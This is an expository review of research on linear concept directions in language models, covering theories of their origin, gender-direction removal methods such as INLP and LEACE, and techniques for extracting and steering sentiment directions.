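The difference between two vectors again encodes the logarithm of a ratio, but the context is now a whole text instead of a single word. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) build on this in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They assume a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts, and the text settles some of them and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, and the next token, "king" or "queen", settles both.

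Jiang and colleagues first consider texts that leave gender open. Suppose that the odds of a female token against the corresponding male one are the same after all such texts, for example 2 to 3. Then u_queen − u_king and u_woman − u_man both have a dot product of log(2/3), or about −0.41, with the final activation for each text. The two differences must therefore be equal within the space spanned by these activations. The odds are constant in this way if the concepts are independent of one another, but Jiang and colleagues consider this condition too strict for real language, where the odds vary with the context.

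The second argument concerns texts that determine the gender of the next word. After a text that calls for a female word, the probabilities of both "king" and "man" should be close to zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the dot products of the activation with u_queen − u_king and u_woman − u_man. Many directions for these differences would work. For example, if the activation is (2, 1) after texts that call for a female word and (−2, 1) after texts that call for a male one, then (3, 1) and (3, −2) both work, since each has a positive dot product with the first activation and a negative one with the second.

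Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, nevertheless approaches one direction, (1, 0), which separates the two activations by the widest margin. The task is the same for both pairs of words, so their differences end up parallel. Researchers call this tendency an implicit bias. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) explains that the bias comes from the training objective and the algorithm, without an added term that rewards it.

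Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified problem with one concept and fixed activations. They extend the proof to training that also changes the activations, provided the relevant vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. The difference between the activations for the two kinds of text then lines up with the same direction.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the researchers chose the dependencies between concepts at random, so the first argument's condition of matching odds did not generally hold. The unembedding differences for the same concept still had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, which suggests that linear representations do not require matching odds. In Llama 2, the differences for the same concept also lined up, though less closely. Those for different concepts were almost perpendicular, but this is weak evidence because random directions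 in such a large space would be too.

### Frequent facts

Jiang and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect linear representations in general, but only some relations have them. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared 24 factual relations in OLMo 1B and 7B, whose training data are public, and in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

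They tested for a more flexible kind of linearity than a parallelogram. Take the text "Miles Davis plays the", which the model should continue with "trumpet". If s is the activation for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and o the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet", the question is whether a single matrix W and vector b give

o ≈ W s + b

for all musicians and their instruments. In a parallelogram, W would leave s unchanged and only the step b would remain. The researchers estimated W from eight examples per relation by measuring how small changes in s affect o. They then used W to work out how to edit the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model would answer "guitar", the instrument of another musician. The share of edits that succeed is the relation's causality score.

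This score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two terms of a relation occurred together in the training data, on average. The correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59) were lower. Above a certain number of co-occurrences, the average score exceeded 0.9:

| Model | Co-occurrences needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 2,000 |
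| OLMo 1B | 4,000 |

The smallest model needed the most examples, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size. The stage of training did not seem to matter. Merullo and colleagues examined eight versions of the OLMo models, saved at points between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training. Even in the earliest version, relations that had passed the threshold were very likely to have a high score.

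The link is strong enough to be used in reverse, to estimate how often a term occurred in a model's training data. A statistical model fitted to OLMo 7B estimated these counts for the objects of other relations in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a version that used only GPT-J's accuracy and the probabilities of its answers. Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

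A model can also recall facts without representing the relation linearly. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. How the model retrieves these facts is unknown.

None of this shows that frequency causes linearity. Testing that would require retraining models on altered data, which Merullo and colleagues considered too expensive. For eight common-sense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation was only 0.42, possibly because co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often a text expresses such a relation. The deletion experiments with word embeddings are also a reason for caution, since the regularity survived without any direct co-occurrence of the pairs. Both results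 can be true, because a word's gender is reflected throughout its contexts, whereas a model may have few ways to learn a star's constellation other than from texts that mention both.

### The middle layers

Jiang and colleagues' argument applies only to the final activation and the unembedding vectors, because it relies on the softmax function following directly. At a middle layer, many nonlinear layers still lie between the activation and the prediction, and in principle they could decode a concept stored along a curve just as well as one stored along a line.

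Lee and colleagues point out, however, that the evidence for linear representations is often clearest in the middle layers. In one study they cite, which covered six traits including sycophancy and truthfulness, probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The nonlinear representations in their survey come most often from the last layer, the only layer where the theory predicts linearity.

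Merullo and colleagues' maps start at a middle layer, so they show that the layers above it can act almost linearly for frequent facts, but not why training leads to this. Henighan and Olah suggested in 2023 that networks tend to store information in a form that takes little computation to retrieve. A linear form would qualify, since a later layer can read it with a single matrix multiplication, but Lee and colleagues regard the idea as largely speculative. It also does not explain why linear structure so often weakens towards the final layers, even though the residual stream carries the output of every earlier layer forward. Later layers may obscure a concept as they prepare the next-token prediction. Skean and colleagues offered reasons in 2025 why middle layers often provide better representations in general, but not why those representations should be linear.

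## How is a gender direction found, and what happens when it is removed?

In the attribute model of the previous section, gender has its own direction, and a word's projection onto it gives the word's gender. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for such a direction in real embeddings. If a search engine uses embeddings that place "computer programmer" closer to "John" than to "Mary", it may rank John's web page higher than Mary's. They wanted to remove such stereotypes from the embeddings while keeping the information that a queen is female.

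### Finding the direction

The researchers used word2vec embeddings with 300 dimensions, trained on Google News, and scaled every vector to length 1. Because the difference between a single pair of words can reflect more than gender, they combined ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John, in three steps:

1. Centre each pair by subtracting its midpoint from both vectors. This removes what the two words share (being a parent, for "mother" and "father") and leaves two opposite vectors, each half the difference between the words.
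2. Find the main axis of these vectors with principal component analysis. This is the line on which their squared projections have the largest sum.
3. Take a vector of length 1 along this axis as the gender direction g, and project other words onto it.

In the Google News embeddings, the first axis explained most of the variance (here, the sum of the squared lengths of the ten differences) and far more than any other axis. It would explain all of the variance if the differences were parallel, but only roughly a tenth, like each of the other nine main axes, if they were random. The ten pairs therefore mostly share one direction.

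To compare the embeddings with human judgement, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten crowd workers in the United States whether various occupations were stereotypically female, male or neutral. They also projected the occupations onto the simpler direction she − he. The most extreme words were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. The projections had only a moderate rank correlation with the ratings, 0.51. Their correlation with projections from GloVe embeddings, which were trained on different text, was 0.81.

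Most occupations lie almost at right angles to the gender direction, g. Across 327 occupations, the absolute cosine similarity with g averaged 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for a random direction in 300 dimensions.

### Neutralising and equalising

The correction has two steps, neutralising and equalising. Neutralising removes the component along g from every word that should have no gender, then scales the result back to length 1. To find these words, the researchers listed 218 gendered words from dictionary definitions, trained a linear classifier to find similar ones, and treated all the others as neutral. Equalising adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in gender. It replaces the parts perpendicular to g with their average, and gives the two words opposite components along g, just large enough to restore length 1.

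Suppose that g = (1, 0, 0) in a space with three dimensions. The table follows the word "babysit" through both steps.

| | babysit | grandmother | grandfather | Similarity of babysit to grandmother | Similarity of babysit to grandfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| After neutralising | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.64 | 0.48 |
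| After equalising | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) | (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Neutralising alone leaves "babysit" closer to "grandmother", because the grandparents also differ in the other two coordinates. Equalising removes this difference, but it can also remove useful ones. For example, "grandfather" can be used as a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", a sense that "grandmother" lacks.

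The researchers tested the correction by generating 150 pairs of words analogous to she–he. Most raters judged 19% of the pairs to be stereotypes before the correction and 6% afterwards. Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0%. They also examined what they called indirect bias, in which two neutral words are similar because both have the same gender association. In the original embeddings, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". Removing the component along g from "receptionist" and "softball" reduced their similarity by 67%. However, "bookkeeper" was still among the five occupations closest to the softball end of the softball–football axis after the correction.

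### Why the words still group by gender

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that other words behave like "bookkeeper". They took the 500 most female-associated and 500 most male-associated words in the original embeddings, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and clustered their corrected vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' former gender associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the former associations with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the correction.

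The small cosines help explain this. A word with a cosine similarity of 0.08 to g loses only 0.6% of its squared length when we remove its component along g. It hardly moves, so it keeps nearly all its neighbours. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

If the words' projections on g are zero, g no longer separates them, but other directions that were correlated with g may still do so. Suppose the first coordinate is gender, and "nurse" is (0.3, 0.8), "receptionist" (0.2, 0.7), "captain" (−0.3, −0.8) and "boss" (−0.2, −0.7). Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves the second, which still perfectly separates "nurse" and "receptionist" from "captain" and "boss". According to Gonen and Goldberg, the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

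The second coordinate in this example could represent a topic rather than gender. The most male-associated words in Gonen and Goldberg's test included "rookie" and "training camp", so some of the clustering may separate sport from other subjects. Their results therefore do not show how much of the remaining structure is about gender itself. This matters less for their practical concern, because a program that screens job applications could learn to favour men from such words even if it had no access to applicants' gender.

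### Removing one direction after another

If other directions still predict gender, one can look for them and remove them too. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the component along the classifier's weight vector from all the data, and trains a new classifier on what is left. The procedure repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common label. (The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero.)

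"Null It Out" applied iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to GloVe embeddings. Each round trains a linear classifier to separate female-associated from male-associated words, then removes the direction it learned. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked differences such as woman − man reduced it only to 80.7%.

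Some gender information remained after the removal. A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the gender association with 85.0% accuracy. For professions, the share of male-associated words among the nearest neighbours still correlated with the original projection on the gender direction, at 0.73 compared with 0.85 before.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But the number of rounds of removal also depends on how each direction is chosen. Suppose that activations average (1, 1) for women and (−1, −1) for men, and that the second coordinate is much noisier. A classifier will rely mainly on the first coordinate, so its direction will be close to (1, 0). Removing (1, 0) leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the next classifier can still use the second coordinate to predict gender. If we instead remove the direction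 of the difference between the averages, (1, 1), both averages become (0, 0) in one step.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues tested this idea in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), using the gender experiments for which Ravfogel and colleagues had used 35 rounds of projection. A single projection along the difference in means was about as effective at keeping linear classifiers from recovering gender, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

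### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* why one step can be enough. They proved that the groups have exactly the same mean if and only if no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any loss function that is convex in the classifier's output, including the one used to train logistic regression.

One direction of the proof starts from equal group means. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's mean, so equal means give equal average scores. With a convex loss, variation around an average can raise the expected loss but never lower it. The best classifier therefore ignores the activation and always outputs the same probabilities, which match the relative sizes of the groups.

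Of the many edits that make the means equal, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. Then it removes the direction that separates the means in the rescaled space and undoes the rescaling.

With two groups, this amounts to moving each activation along the difference in means by a carefully chosen amount. Take the averages (1, 1) and (−1, −1) again, with groups of equal size. Within each group, let the coordinates vary independently, with nine times as much variance in the second. The formula then becomes

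edited activation = (x₁, x₂) − (0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂) × (1, 1)

The factor 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ estimates how much of the concept the activation contains, and it gives most of the weight to x₁, the less noisy coordinate. For the activation (1, 4), the factor is 1.3, and subtracting it from each coordinate gives (−0.3, 2.7). An ordinary projection would weight the coordinates equally, subtract 2.5 from each and move the activation almost twice as far.

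Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using activations from the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. After LEACE was applied, logistic regression predicted the person's gender no better than guessing, while a classifier's accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also compared how often the classifier correctly identified the profession of women and men in the same occupation. The typical gap across occupations fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

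Erasing a concept can also test whether a model uses it. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model evidently depends on linear information about parts of speech. An older erasure method that disturbed the activations more raised the error to 3.24, which would have exaggerated this dependence.

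### What LEACE leaves behind

A nonlinear classifier can still recover gender when the two groups have equal means. If one group's projections are all 0 and the other's are half −1 and half 1, both means are 0, but a classifier that squares the projection separates the groups perfectly. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

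Some linear scores can also stay informative. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee concerns expected loss, whereas the AUROC measures ranking. Suppose four women have projections of 3, −1, −1 and −1, and four men each have 0. The means are equal, but the man scores higher in 12 of the 16 woman-man pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Women and men can have the same mean overall but different means among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed this problem, and in their biography experiments they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the LEACE-edited activations, its accuracy rose slightly to 78.1%, but the gap between women and men went back up to 0.158. This may be because the gap compares people within a profession,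 where erasure across the whole dataset gives no guarantee.

### Grammatical gender, a person's gender and stereotypes

Lee and colleagues note that studies use "gender" for different features. Some examine word pairs such as king–queen, while others examine which pronoun a model predicts for a nurse. The term can refer to at least three different things. Grammatical gender is a property of nouns, such as the Spanish *luna* (moon), which is feminine. A person's gender can be part of a word's meaning, as in "sister". A stereotype links gender to a word that does not specify it, such as "nurse".

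Some evidence suggests that grammatical gender has a separate direction. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, collected about 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French. They placed the nouns in neutral template sentences and computed the difference in means between masculine and feminine nouns in the last layer of BERT-type models. Removing this direction reduced the gap between masculine and feminine nouns by 96% to 99%, but it reduced the gap between male and female occupation terms, such as *actor* and *actriz*, by only 8% to 24%. The two kinds of gender therefore seem to overlap only partly.

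Across all the settings Xiao and Li tried, removing the difference in means reduced the noun gap by 93% on average, against 77% for the weights of a linear classifier (a support vector machine). They suggest that averaging cancels out noise. A simpler explanation, based on the theorem behind LEACE, is that removing the difference in means makes the means equal, so almost no gap should remain in any direction. The high score for nouns is therefore close to automatic, and the occupation terms are the more informative test. Spanish and French are closely related, so other languages may behave differently.

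A person's gender is harder to separate from stereotypes. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) applied the 2016 method to four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used nine of the original pairs, leaving out Mary–John because they wanted to test the direction on names. They averaged each word's activations over 6,000 sentences. The first axis explained 32% to 42% of the variance, still much more than any other axis.

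They then tried to predict whether each of 470 first names was mostly female or male, using either the full activation or only its projection on this axis:

| Model | Full activation | Projection only | Projection on a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

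Using one number worked about as well as using thousands, or better, except in Mistral. The projection for a name also increased with the share of people with that name who are women.

The same direction, though built from words such as "she" and "daughter", also picked up stereotypes about jobs. When a prompt named a person, gave an occupation and then repeated the name, the second occurrence of the name had a more female projection if the occupation was mostly female, such as nurse. The shift was usually largest for names common among both women and men.

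The projection was less reliable as a warning of biased behaviour. When An and colleagues put different names into the same biographies, Llama recognised pastors more often when the name was male and dietitians more often when it was female. For each of 28 occupations, they compared this bias with how closely the projection tracked the probability of the correct job. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. But the projection did not reveal the bias for nurses and journalists, and it falsely indicated one for physicians and accountants.

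It is difficult to remove a gender stereotype from a model without also weakening its factual knowledge of gender. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) compared prompts such as "The sister is nice, isn't", where "she" follows from the meaning of "sister", with versions about a nurse, where "she" is a stereotype. It then set to zero the 50 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed most to stereotyped answers. The probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, but the probability of the correct answer on the factual prompts also fell, from 91% to 80%, which a test covering only stereotypes would have missed.

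Each of these neurons is a single coordinate inside a feedforward network, so the result does not rule out separate directions that combine many coordinates. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) report in *Dual Debiasing* that a method designed to protect factual gender can preserve it while reducing stereotypes, which suggests that the two are at least partly separable.

The examples researchers choose can mix gender with gender stereotypes. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) derives a gender direction from sentences that contain both explicit gender markers and stereotypical traits, so the direction may reflect either or both.

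*It's How You Ask* (2026) separately varied the name at the end of a message and whether the wording was more typical of women or men. Linear probes identified the gender of the name with at most 72% accuracy and the style of wording with over 97%. Only the changes in wording affected the model's answers.

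## How is a sentiment direction extracted from a language model?

Sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, depends heavily on context. "Doubt" is a negative word, but "don't doubt it" is encouraging. A sentiment direction should therefore describe activations, which reflect context, rather than token embeddings. Researchers have tried most of the known extraction methods on sentiment and emotion, so these concepts are useful for comparing the methods.

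### The sentiment neuron

In the best-known early result, a single coordinate was enough to represent sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews, with the only task of predicting the next byte (usually one character). The model was a recurrent network, an older design that summarizes the preceding text in one vector, which here had 4,096 coordinates.

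Radford and colleagues then used logistic regression to classify reviews from these vectors, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. One coordinate stood out, and a cut-off on it alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 coordinates. The researchers also fixed this coordinate at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. The model produced praise ("Best hammock ever!") at 1 and complaints at −1, though some of the complaints still contained positive sentences.

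Since a transformer's residual stream does not favour single coordinates, later researchers had to search for the direction.

### Five methods

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of finding a sentiment direction. They used GPT-2 small and several Pythia models, which are small by current standards (up to 2.8 billion parameters). Their examples were short templated film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", followed by the start of a conclusion that the model should complete with a word like "terrible". They extracted the directions from activations at the adjective and kept the verbs for testing.

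1. Difference in means subtracts the average activation for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones.
2. K-means with two clusters ignores the labels. It starts with two centres, assigns each activation to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The direction runs from one centre to the other.
3. Logistic regression trains a linear probe on the labels. The direction is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1.
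4. Principal component analysis also ignores the labels. The direction is the main axis of the activations, the vector v of length 1 with the largest sum of ((activation − mean) · v)².
5. Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses the direction by its effect on the model's output.

DAS needs pairs of prompts with opposite sentiment. Let a be the activation from one prompt and b the activation from the other. For a candidate direction θ of length 1, the program swaps the component along θ:

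patched activation = a − (a · θ)θ + (b · θ)θ

The rest of the model then runs on the patched activation. Gradient descent adjusts θ, but not the model, to make the following difference as large as possible on average:

score of the word that fits b − score of the word that fits a

If a comes from a negative review and b from a positive one, a good θ makes the model answer "great" instead of "terrible".

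The other four methods can give different directions from the same activations. For example, suppose two positive adjectives have the activations (2, 3) and (2, −1), and two negative ones have (−2, 1) and (−2, −3).

| Method | Uses labels? | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Yes | (0.89, 0.45) |
| K-means | No | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Logistic regression | Yes | (1, 0) |
| Principal component analysis | No | (0.62, 0.79) |

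The averages are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), so their difference is (4, 2), or (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length 1. K-means finds the same two groups without the labels. Logistic regression approaches (1, 0), which separates the groups by the widest margin, if it is trained for long enough without a penalty on large weights. Principal component analysis doesn't distinguish variation within groups from variation between them, so its direction tilts towards the noisy second coordinate. The table omits DAS because the direction it finds depends on what the later layers do with the activation.

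Difference in means gives the same direction as Fisher's discriminant, a classical linear classifier, if the activations within each group vary equally in all directions (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*). The example does not meet this condition because all the variation within each group is in the second coordinate.

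### How similar are the directions?

Tigges and colleagues computed the cosine similarities between the five directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small:

| | K-means | Logistic regression | Difference in means | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| K-means | | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | | | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Difference in means | | | | 0.95 |

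A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of the extracted directions. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the methods all find noisy versions of one direction. The similarities are far above chance, but 0.73 corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees. All the methods also used the same list of adjectives, so the directions may share some of that list's peculiarities.

To test whether the directions applied to ordinary text, the researchers projected tokens from web pages onto each direction and asked GPT-4 to label the tokens with the most extreme projections. Classifying these tokens by the sign of their projection was 78% accurate with the k-means direction and 89% accurate with the logistic regression direction, with the other methods in between. Tokens in the middle of the range were mostly neutral. The researchers checked GPT-4's labels only briefly.

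### Negation

Negation can show whether these projections reflect more than a list of positive and negative words, because it reverses the sentiment of a phrase without changing the negated word. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" had negative projections in the first layers of GPT-2 small and positive ones a few layers later.

Tigges and colleagues repeated this with 27 examples, comparing the projection of the negated word at layers 1 and 10. The projection changed sides in 100% of cases with logistic regression, 96% with DAS and k-means, 89% with difference in means and 78% with principal components. The typical change was less than half as large with the last two methods as with DAS. Some individual neurons seem to contribute to the reversal, such as one in layer 3 that responds to "hesitate" when it follows a negation, as in "would not hesitate".

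### Swapping the sentiment component

The researchers then tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They used pairs of prompts with opposite sentiment, swapped the component along each direction at one layer of Pythia 1.4B, and counted how often the answer changed from positive to negative or the reverse. One test used template reviews with new adjectives. The other used 460 pairs of phrases that the model had classified correctly, taken from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of human-labeled sentences from real film reviews. The table gives the result for each method at its best layer.

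| Method | Template reviews flipped | Treebank phrases flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal components | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

All five methods did much better than a random direction, but only DAS flipped more than a fifth of the Treebank answers. DAS has an advantage here because its training optimises almost exactly what the test measures (a later section examines why the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it). Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit its examples and push activations outside their normal range. But DAS learned its direction from the template reviews, so overfitting to them cannot explain its success on the Treebank.

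When DAS could use more than one direction, the share of flipped Treebank answers fell to 49.0% with two directions and 39.4% with three. This supports the idea that sentiment has one main direction, at least among structure that transfers from the templates to real reviews. It does not explain why 46.5% of answers stayed the same with a single direction. The model may carry some sentiment information in other directions, or recover it from activations at other layers.

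Directions from the middle layers transferred best to the Treebank. If the direction only reflected the embeddings of positive and negative words, we would expect the first or last layer to work best. The researchers speculate that the middle layers form more abstract concepts. In Pythia, projections in the middle layers also matched the sentiment of a French translation of *Harry Potter*, although the direction came from English adjectives. Projections in the first few layers did not, probably because the model splits French words into uninformative pieces.

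### Sentiment stored at commas and names

A language model can store the sentiment of a phrase on neutral words as well as emotional ones. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found attention heads (units within an attention layer) that copied sentiment from a prompt's adjective and verb to the second occurrence of the neutral word "movie". Other heads then used the sentiment stored there to predict the next word.

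This was clearer in a harder task, where the prompt describes two people, such as John, who hates parties, and Mary, who loves them. Both are invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "John feels very", which the model should complete with "nervous" rather than "excited". In Pythia 2.8B, several important heads read from the comma after "John hates parties" and wrote to the second "John" and to "feels", where later heads could use the information.

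To measure the role of the commas, the researchers swapped in values from a prompt with the preferences reversed, while keeping the attention patterns fixed. They measured how much this reduced the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect answers:

| Values replaced | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| Phrases and their commas | 75% |
| Phrases without the commas | 38% |
| Commas only | 37% |

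The commas therefore mattered about as much as the phrases. In a related test, the full stop after a preference mattered 0.29 times as much as the phrase before it. The ratio rose to 1.15 after the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens, so the model relied more on the summary stored at the full stop when the original phrase was further away.

The last experiment used the Treebank again. The researchers selected reviews with at least one comma that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

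Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered performance by 19 points, only slightly more than removing the sentiment direction alone. For this task, nearly all the useful information at the commas seems to lie along that direction.

### Searching a dictionary of directions

All five methods start with a concept and look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. It learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and the researcher then looks for the concept in the dictionary. Its first half calculates a strength for every dictionary direction:

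strengths f = ReLU(W · activation + c)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half uses the strengths to rebuild the activation from the dictionary directions d₁, d₂ and so on, plus a constant vector:

reconstruction = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

In the standard version, training adjusts the weights and the dictionary to minimise

squared distance between activation and reconstruction + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

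The second term penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets how strongly. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.8, 2.4) equals 1.8 times the first direction plus 2.4 times the second, and also 3 times the third. The strengths sum to 4.2 in the first case and 3 in the second, so training favours the single direction. The dictionary can have many more directions than the space has dimensions, which fits the idea of superposition.

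To find sentiment, a researcher could search a dictionary of directions for those whose strengths differ most between positive and negative reviews, and read the texts in which each is strongest. This approach can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from such a dictionary. However, the dictionary may not contain a single direction that matches the researcher's concept. Tigges and colleagues suspect that their sentiment direction could split into several more specific ones.

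Starting from labelled examples is simpler if the concept is known in advance. In GPT-2 small, 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives were enough to find a usable sentiment direction. Pham and colleagues cite growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple linear methods.

### The recursive feature machine

A newer method trains a nonlinear classifier but still produces a single direction. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which *Science* published in 2026. The team included researchers from UC San Diego and MIT. The method, called a recursive feature machine, has five steps:

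1. Train a predictor f to estimate the label of an activation, 1 with the concept and 0 without it. The predictor uses kernel ridge regression, which bases its estimate on how similar the activation is to each training example.
2. At every training example, compute the gradient of f, the vector along which the prediction rises fastest.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a matrix, and average these matrices to get M.
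4. Use M to recalculate the similarities, then repeat from step 1 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Take the main eigenvector of M as the concept direction, and reverse its sign if projections on it fall as the labels rise.

The similarity of two activations x and z is

exp(−√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)) / L)

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the first round, M is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. In later rounds, differences along directions that strongly affected the prediction count more.

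For example, gradients of (2, 1) and (2, −1) give a matrix M with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its main eigenvector is (1, 0), the direction in which f changes most on average across the two points. If f were linear, the gradient would be the same vector w everywhere, and the method would return w. A nonlinear predictor is useful because it can fit labels that no weighted sum predicts well.

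Beaglehole and colleagues extracted directions for hundreds of concepts. They report that the directions transfer well between human languages, that several can be combined, and that newer and larger models are easier to steer.

### Which token to use

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) compared this method with four simpler ones in Llama 3.1 8B, using 512 concepts that included moods, fears and areas of expertise. For each concept, they prompted the model to comment on general statements such as "Truth is objective", and in half of the prompts they also told it to adopt the relevant mood or role. They extracted a direction at each layer, added these directions while the model answered five questions, and asked GPT-4o whether the answers fitted the concept.

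Every prompt ended with the same few tokens, including two markers that open and close the header before the model's reply. The table shows the share of successful answers for the direction taken from the activation at each marker.

| Method | Moods, opening marker | Moods, closing marker | Fears, opening marker | Fears, closing marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 53.9% | 97.1% | 72.5% | 5.9% |
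| Principal components | 49.6% | 95.7% | 72.5% | 4.6% |
| Linear regression | 51.0% | 95.9% | 33.7% | 6.9% |
| Logistic regression | 72.9% | 98.2% | 59.8% | 8.3% |
| Recursive feature machine | 72.5% | 99.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% |

The choice of token mattered more than the choice of method. At the closing marker, all five methods steered moods almost perfectly and fears hardly at all. At the opening marker, steering worked much better for fears and worse for moods. A researcher who tried only the closing marker might wrongly conclude that the model has no usable directions for fears. The scores are somewhat inflated because they count only the best answer to each question from several steering strengths.

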